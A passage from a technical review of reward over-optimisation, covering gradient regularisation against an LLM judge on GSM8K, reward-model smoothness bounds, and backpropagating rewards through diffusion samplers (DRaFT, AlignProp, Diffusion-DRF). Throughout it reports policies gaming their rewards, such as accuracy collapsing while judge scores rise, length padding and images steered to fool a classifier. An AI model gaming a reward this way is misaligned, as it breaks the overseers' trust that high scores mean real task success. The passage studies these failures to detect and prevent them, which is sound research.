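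The largest effects appeared when a language model acted as the judge, a setup that is reinforcement learning but not preference training. The policies solved problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, saw the correct answer and graded each response from 1 to 5. The table shows true accuracy on the test set, including for runs that replaced the judge with an exact rule-based check. The 0.5B results are averages over three seeds, and the 1.5B results come from single runs.

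| Training | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge | 0.5B, exact check | 1.5B, exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without regularisation, the 1.5B policy went from solving over a third of the problems to solving almost none. In the 0.5B runs, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then fell, and the gradient norm increased as the exploitation began. This is what we would expect from the example with the HTML tags.

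Gradient regularisation helped much less when an exact check replaced the judge, adding only about three or four points over unregularised training. Most of its benefit with the judge therefore probably came from preventing exploitation. The KL penalty may have performed below its best, because Ackermann and colleagues reused its coefficient from the preference experiments without retuning it. They also left $\gamma$ unchanged, but they tried two learning rates for gradient regularisation and found the larger one better.

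### Maxima that are flat but wrong

Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularisation may favour maxima that are flat but incorrect. If a proxy reward has such maxima, the method could cause exploitation, and a low gradient norm would be misleading. They didn't observe this in their experiments and say they know of no proxy reward with this property.

A policy could plausibly exploit a preference for length without encountering large gradients. Suppose a reward model adds 0.05 for each extra sentence, up to 40 sentences, and the bonus then levels off. A policy that pads its answers can gain 2 points, as much as it gained from the stray tags, but the rewards for similar answers never differ by more than about 0.05. Beyond 40 sentences, the policy is on a broad plateau where sharpness and gradient norm are both low. A KL penalty would still discourage the change in style, but gradient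 regularisation alone would not.

A developer who monitors the gradient norm should therefore also have a second reward model or a human reader score some responses, even when the norm is steady. A sudden spike is a good reason to look at the responses.

### Is a deeper reward model easier to exploit?

If narrow peaks are the problem, a steeper reward model should be easier to exploit, and there is a simple argument that depth makes networks steeper. *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that a network's slope is at most the product of its layers' largest slopes. With a gain of up to two per residual block, this bound is about $10^{19}$ for a 32-layer Transformer, which has 64 blocks, and $10^{48}$ for an 80-layer one, which has 160.

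A bound that large is almost useless for estimating the actual slope. The slope reaches the product only if, at every layer, the direction stretched most lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) compares the bound with the largest slope measured on real images. For ResNet50, an image classifier with 50 layers, the bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger. In an example small enough to sample the whole input space, the true maximum slope was about 144, the largest slope at the training points was 136, and the product bound was 389.

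They also looked for steeper places in a smaller classifier by blending the images where its slope was largest, but this raised the slopes by less than a factor of two. A policy may reach steeper places than blending did, since training keeps pushing it towards unusual responses with high scores. Slopes measured on ordinary data could therefore be smaller than those a policy reaches, although probably not by 40 orders of magnitude.

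Theory doesn't settle the question either. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) proves bounds on the largest slope of a random network, but the gap between the upper and lower bounds grows exponentially with depth. *Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proves that depth can make a network more or less robust, depending on how its weights are initialized and how far training moves them. A reward model built on a pretrained backbone doesn't closely match any of these cases.

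Comparing the slopes of two reward models also requires a common scale. Dividing every score by ten makes a reward model ten times less steep without changing any ranking, and with a KL penalty it has the same effect as raising the penalty's coefficient tenfold. A fair comparison would divide the change in score after a harmless edit by the typical spread of scores between responses. No published experiment seems to have done this for reward models that differ only in depth. The closest evidence is a weak finding by Gao and colleagues that reward models with the same validation loss are about equally robust whatever their size. This suggests that depth alone isn't a danger.

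### Putting a limit on the slope

Developers could also limit a reward model's slope directly, most strictly by capping how much every layer can stretch a vector. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues did this while pretraining language models with 145 million parameters in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025). With a guaranteed slope of at most 10, the model predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to loosen the caps until the guaranteed upper bound on the slope rose to $10^{264}$.

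Even the loosely capped model was much more stable than its bound guarantees. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model. The caps may therefore help even when the bound is too loose to be useful. A tight limit on the whole network seems like a bad choice for a reward model, which must be able to give very different scores to inputs that differ only slightly, such as the two Go functions.

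There seems to be no published test of such caps, or of spectral normalisation, on a reward model trained from preferences. The nearest tests are on value networks in ordinary reinforcement learning, where spectral normalisation also made Bjorck and colleagues' deeper agents work. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) finds that gradient penalties performed worse than spectral normalisation in simple Atari-like games. Allowing slopes somewhat above one let more layers be normalised and improved results, but a limit of 10 was too loose to help. *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) notes that stronger smoothing makes a value network less able to represent what it needs to.

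Penalties that act only near real examples are less restrictive. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested one on language reward models. For each preference pair, the method shifts the tokens' embedding vectors slightly in the direction that most increases the Bradley–Terry loss, then trains the model on both the original and shifted versions. The model learns to keep its ranking under small shifts, but its score can still change sharply away from the training examples.

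They combined this with training on misspelled words, swapped tokens and irrelevant inserted sentences, and penalised the model whenever such an edit raised a response's score. Reward models trained with a combination of these methods were harder to exploit in RLHF and produced better-aligned policies. Because the methods were combined, we can't tell how much the small shifts contributed. Tamber and colleagues left out a penalty for scoring paraphrases differently because it added little robustness against their attacks. This is less encouraging than the result from *reWordBench*.

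Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, flatten the reward without retraining the reward model. Their policies are image generators that learn by following the reward model's slope with respect to the image. The method replaces the score of an image $x$ with approximately the lowest score nearby:

$$\min_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho} r(x+\epsilon) \;\approx\; r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|}\right)$$

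An image on a narrow peak gets a low flattened score, because a small step of length $\rho$ leads off the peak. The method also applies a worst-case change to the generator's weights, much as SAM does.

Kim and Sim first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 against one reward model, HPSv2, and tracked how far the HPSv2 score fell after such a step. The larger the fall, the worse the images scored on two other reward models, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. The size of the fall and the other models' scores both change during training, so the correlations could partly reflect training time alone.

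The training results are stronger evidence. Fine-tuning with AlignProp, an existing method, lowered the score on PickScore, another reward model, from 20.55 to 20.21, while flattening raised it to 21.53. But flattening also raised the HPSv2 score, which training optimises, from 24.93 to 32.02. A method that only prevented exploitation would more likely lower that score, so some of the gain may come from better optimisation. The evaluation relied mostly on other reward models, with a small study of 17 people as a check.

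## What happens when gradients flow through the reward model into the policy?

Kim and Sim fine-tuned image generators with pathwise gradients, which run from the score back through the reward model to the pixels and then into the generator.

Language models can't learn this way because tokens are discrete. A text reward model can compute how its score would change if a word's vector moved slightly, but the moved vector wouldn't match any word. Pixels can change by any amount, so the experiments below use diffusion models, which generate images and video.

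Most of the image experiments use reward models trained on human preferences. The main video experiment takes its reward from a general-purpose vision-language model, so it doesn't require training a reward model or collecting preference labels. The image and video experiments both vary the length of the gradient's path without changing any network, so differences in width or parameter count can't explain the results.

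### The chain rule through the sampler

A diffusion model starts from random noise $x_T$ and removes some of it at each of $T$ steps. At step $t$, a network $\epsilon_\theta$, the denoiser, predicts the noise in $x_t$ for the prompt $c$. DDIM, a common sampler, uses the prediction to estimate the clean image $\hat x_0$, then adds back a smaller amount of the same noise:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)}{\alpha_t}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\,\hat x_0 + \sigma_{t-1}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)$$

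Here $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set how much image and how much noise $x_t$ contains. Every step uses the same weights $\theta$, so the gradient of the reward has one term for each step:

$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0,c) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} D_t^\top\, B_{t-1}^\top \cdots B_1^\top\; \nabla_{x_0} r(x_0,c), \qquad B_t = \frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}, \quad D_t = \frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial \theta}$$

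$B_t$ is the Jacobian of a whole sampling step, and $D_t$ is the direct effect of the weights at that step. The factor $\nabla_{x_0} r$ contains the Jacobians of all the reward model's layers. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image called a latent, so there the factor also contains the Jacobians of the decoder that turns the latent into pixels.

In the sum, the term for the final sampling step, $t=1$, crosses the denoiser once, and the term for the first step, $t=T$, crosses it $T$ times. The 1,530-layer path in the first section's example is therefore the longest of 50 paths, and the shortest has 60 layers.

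A sampling step resembles a residual block. Substituting the first DDIM formula into the second and differentiating gives

$$B_t = \frac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}\,I + \left(\sigma_{t-1} - \frac{\alpha_{t-1}\sigma_t}{\alpha_t}\right)\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial x_t}$$

The direct route has a gain slightly above one at each step. In Stable Diffusion, $\alpha$ rises from about 0.07 to nearly 1 during sampling, so the direct route alone multiplies a gradient by about 14 over the whole chain. The second term outweighs this growth in any direction that the denoiser treats purely as noise, and the step's gain there is $\sigma_{t-1}/\sigma_t$, which is below one. A long chain can therefore enlarge the gradient in some directions and shrink it in others.

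Memory is a more immediate obstacle. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimated that full backpropagation through Stable Diffusion would take about a terabyte of memory per image. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the 800 million original weights and trains about 800,000 added ones, halved this. Gradient checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, then cut it to 15 gigabytes, though neither technique shortens the gradient's path.

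### DRaFT

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT and tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 sampling steps. The full version uses the whole sum above. DRaFT-$K$ treats $x_K$ as a constant during backpropagation, which keeps only the terms from $t=1$ to $t=K$. The model still generates the image in 50 steps, but the gradient goes back through only the last $K$.

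With $K=1$, the gradient depends on a single noisy latent for each image. DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") reduces this randomness by adding a little fresh noise to the finished image, removing it in one step and scoring the result. It does this twice and adds the reward gradients to the original one. DRaFT-LV learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 with only about 10% more computation, because generating the image takes most of the computation.

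The main experiment ran for 10,000 training steps against HPSv2, a reward model fine-tuned on human choices between pairs of images. The table shows the average HPSv2 score on test prompts.

| Training | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2695 |
| DRaFT-50 (full backpropagation) | 0.3033 |
| DRaFT-30 | 0.3116 |
| DRaFT-10 | 0.3431 |
| DRaFT-5 | 0.3500 |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.3467 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.3536 |

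Full backpropagation achieved less than half the gain of DRaFT-1, although it computes the exact derivative and DRaFT-1 ignores 49 of the 50 terms. DRaFT-1 can work because the steps share their weights, so an update computed at the last step also changes the other 49. When Clark and colleagues used the trained LoRA weights in only the last few steps, the images barely changed. The weights had to be active for at least 10 to 20 steps to make a substantial difference.

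Exploding gradients probably caused the poor result at $K=50$, since gradient norms grew with $K$. DRaFT-50 performed considerably better when gradient norms were limited to 0.001 than when the limit was 1,000, while DRaFT-1 performed almost the same with every limit. The optimiser, AdamW, may be part of the reason a tight limit helped DRaFT-50, because it shrinks its updates after large gradients. Without a tight limit, one gradient 100 times the usual size would cut the next updates to about 30% of normal with the settings in these runs.

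Clipping didn't close the gap, however, and it can't change a gradient's direction. For $K$ above 30, the gradient was nearly at right angles to that of DRaFT-1. Suppose the last step contributes a vector of length 1 and the earlier steps together contribute a perpendicular one of length 10. Clipping their sum to length 1 shrinks the last step's contribution to about 0.1. The earlier steps' contribution is correct for a tiny change in the weights, but over such a long path it may be wrong for a change of normal size. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to DRaFT-50, because all the variants used the same learning rate.

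### AlignProp's random cut-off

Full backpropagation failed more dramatically for Prabhudesai and colleagues, whose model, within two epochs, produced the same image for every prompt. Their method, AlignProp, avoids this by drawing a new $K$ between 0 and 50 for each update. Of the settings they tried, this random $K$ did best in human evaluations.

The cut-off is random because a fixed one would ignore the early steps completely. With $K$ uniform between 0 and 50, the gradient includes the tenth step from the end about 80% of the time and the fortieth about 22% of the time. The average gradient still differs from the full gradient because the published formula doesn't divide each term by its chance of being included. In effect, the random cut-off gives steps less weight the earlier they are, which may be why it is more stable than full backpropagation.

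Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off the trained LoRA weights during different parts of sampling and found that the early steps mainly affected the image's content and the late steps its fine detail.

### Longer paths in a video model

These 2023 results suggested that short paths were better, but *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) found that longer ones helped, at least up to four steps. The policy is Wan2.1-1.3B, a text-to-video model. The critic is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a frozen vision-language model used in place of a trained reward model. It answers questions about whether a video matches its prompt, obeys physics and looks good.

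Training never samples text from the critic. Each question has a fixed reference answer, "Yes" followed by a short explanation, and the reward is the average log-probability that the critic assigns to the answer's tokens given the video. That probability changes smoothly with the pixels, so a gradient can pass from the answer through the critic into the video model. For questions about physics and visual quality, the critic also receives a real video with the same caption.

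Training used 25 sampling steps. The score is the overall result on VBench-2.0, a separate benchmark for video generators.

| Steps in the gradient's path | VBench-2.0 score | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 52.99 | – |
| $K=1$ | 53.16 | 56 GB |
| $K=2$ | 54.36 | 63 GB |
| $K=3$ | 55.05 | 69 GB |
| $K=4$ | 55.38 | 75 GB |

According to the developers' specifications, Wan2.1-1.3B has 30 layers and the critic has 60, counting its vision and language parts. The longest gradient path, excluding the video decoder, is therefore 180 layers with $K=4$, compared with 90 with $K=1$. Backpropagating through all 25 steps would lengthen it to 810.

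The gains shrink from 1.20 points to 0.69 and then 0.33. Three runs at $K=4$ with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.26, so the last gain could be chance, but the total gain of 2.22 points almost certainly isn't. The GPUs had 80 gigabytes of memory and each extra step used 6 or 7 gigabytes, so $K=5$ would probably not have fitted. The experiment therefore can't show where a longer path stops helping.

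### What could explain the disagreement?

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Clark and colleagues also got a slightly higher score with $K=5$ than with $K=1$. Their large losses came at $K=30$ and $K=50$, which the video experiment didn't test. In both cases, the score could rise with $K$ over the first few steps and fall once the gradients become unstable.

The results differ mainly in how much a single step achieves. In the image experiment, DRaFT-1 achieved 96% of the gain of DRaFT-5, but in the video experiment, $K=1$ achieved only 7% of the gain of $K=4$, which is too little to distinguish from no gain.

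The reward is one plausible reason. A model can raise an aesthetic score with richer colour and detail, which the last steps control, whereas questions about objects, actions and physics concern content that takes shape earlier. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence for this. Other methods that use reward gradients worked well on mostly aesthetic tasks, but their performance dropped sharply on prompts that also required the right objects in the right arrangement. Lee and colleagues argue that the aesthetic tests had hidden the need to train the early, noisy steps.

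To fix this, they computed the reward gradient on the finished image and applied it directly at the early, noisy steps, skipping the Jacobians in between. They also gave those steps more weight, and together these changes raised the reward much faster. The early steps can therefore learn without a long gradient path, although the substitute gradient may point in the wrong direction.

The reward can't be the whole explanation, because short paths can improve content too. After a large DRaFT-LV run on a mixture of three rewards, the model almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", which Stable Diffusion had followed less than half the time.

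The size of a step may also matter. The video model takes half as many steps, and its scheduler moves most of them to high noise levels. If the 25 steps are evenly spaced before this shift, the last step starts from a latent that is about 17% noise, and the fourth-to-last starts at about 49%. The last four steps would then reach well into the period when the content is still changing.

Numerical stability could also differ. The image runs used strong guidance, which adds 7.5 times the difference between the denoiser's predictions with and without the prompt. This can magnify the denoiser's Jacobian at every step, though nobody seems to have tested whether it caused the explosion at $K=50$.

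Finally, the two scores measure different things. DRaFT optimised HPSv2, while the video model was not trained on VBench-2.0. A longer path might improve a video while barely changing the training reward, or raise the training reward without improving anything else. Testing $K$ from 1 to 25 on one model, with an aesthetic reward and a content reward, would distinguish between most of these explanations.

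### Unstable gradients and accurate gradients towards errors

Fine-tuning a policy by backpropagating through a reward model can fail in two ways. Over a long backpropagation path, the gradient can become so large and erratic that training makes little progress. Even when the gradient is accurate, the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

DRaFT-50 is an example of the first failure. It scored low on the reward it was trained to maximise, so reward exploitation can't be the problem. Shortening the gradient path and clipping the gradients both help.

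The second failure also occurs on the shortest path. Clark and colleagues used 45 prompts naming animals and a reward that rates images for beauty. Their methods first improved the images, then produced nearly identical ones with high scores. Even randomly switching off 95% of the units in the reward model (dropout) did not prevent this.

They also deliberately exploited a network's errors by fine-tuning the generator so that a standard image classifier would label its pictures of mice as cats. The animals kept their shape but acquired cat-like textures, because the classifier relies heavily on texture. Training with the classifier's gradient exploited this weakness without anyone having to specify it. Such efficiency is both the main attraction and the main danger of the pathwise route. DRaFT raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than a reinforcement-learning method, so it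 can also reach the reward model's errors much sooner.

The cause of AlignProp's collapse to one image is harder to identify. Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute it to over-optimisation, which is plausible because they saw the reward model being optimised too far. But exploding gradients can also damage a generator until it produces the same image for every prompt. The reward at the time of the collapse would help distinguish the two causes, since over-optimisation should produce a high reward and a damaged generator probably a low one.

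The video experiments show exploitation more clearly because they changed the reward while keeping the model and training data the same. With PickScore, a reward model trained on human choices between images, the VBench-2.0 score fell from 52.99 to 49.62 and a measure of diversity from 58.6 to 29.5. With the question-based reward, diversity rose to 64.4, but the model trained with it also collapsed after about 3,000 steps.

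### Do KL penalties and multiple rewards help?

A KL penalty is the usual defence against exploitation. For a diffusion model, it amounts to penalising the squared difference between the noise predictions of the fine-tuned and the original denoiser. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that the penalty mostly slowed training. When runs with and without it reached similar rewards, their images showed similar kinds of exploitation.

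Comparing the runs at equal reward matters because a slower run always looks safer after the same number of steps. The evidence comes from PPO, a score-function method, and is based on inspecting images rather than on a measured score. It should still apply to pathwise gradients, since the penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors under either kind of gradient.

An earlier test of the pathwise route supports the same conclusion. Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and used PickScore as an outside check. Shrinking the LoRA weights after training, which moves the model partway back to the original, preserved PickScore better than a KL penalty or early stopping. But HPSv2 and PickScore are both fine-tuned versions of the same image model, so they probably share some errors that this check would miss.

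Combining several rewards is more promising because an image then has to be scored too high by all of them at once. If the rewards' errors are independent and equally large, averaging four rewards halves the standard deviation of the error. Averaging does not reduce errors that all the rewards share.

Liang and colleagues first trained on GenEval alone, which checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. The model drew the objects but simplified or left out the background. Adding a human-preference reward brought back richer scenes and delayed this exploitation of the reward, but longer training could still produce it, so they also recommend early stopping. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored lower on GenEval when trained with three rewards together (0.92) than with GenEval alone (0.98).

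*Diffusion-DRF* provides numbers for the pathwise route:

| Questions in the reward | VBench-2.0 score |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 52.99 |
| One type | 51.81 to 52.45 |
| Two types | 53.20 to 53.92 |
| All three types | 55.38 |

Each type of question made the model worse by itself, but all three together made it clearly better. The large gain also required both explanations and real videos for comparison. With all three types but only "Yes" as the target answer and no real videos, the score was 53.02, practically the same as without fine-tuning. Adding only the explanations gave 53.15, and adding only the real videos gave 53.30. Because one critic answers all the questions, its errors are probably less independent than those of separately trained reward models.

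Human judges confirmed part of the improvement. Sixteen annotators compared 600 pairs of videos for how well they followed the prompt. They preferred the fine-tuned model in 29% of judgments and the original in 17%, and called the rest ties. The study didn't include models trained with different rewards, so it can't show whether the question-based reward is harder to exploit than other rewards.

Which steps receive the reward may also matter. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that optimising preferences in the last steps mostly exaggerates local detail and encourages overfitting. Their method uses the preference reward only in the middle of sampling, and it produced better and more varied images than competing methods at the same aesthetic score. If the same holds for pathwise gradients, DRaFT-1 would be the most numerically stable option but would get its gradient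 from the steps where the reward is easiest to exploit. However, the evidence comes from reinforcement learning without reward gradients, and the method also changes the objective in the early and late steps. Lee and colleagues moved more of the training to the noisy early steps and report that their changes did not eliminate reward hacking.
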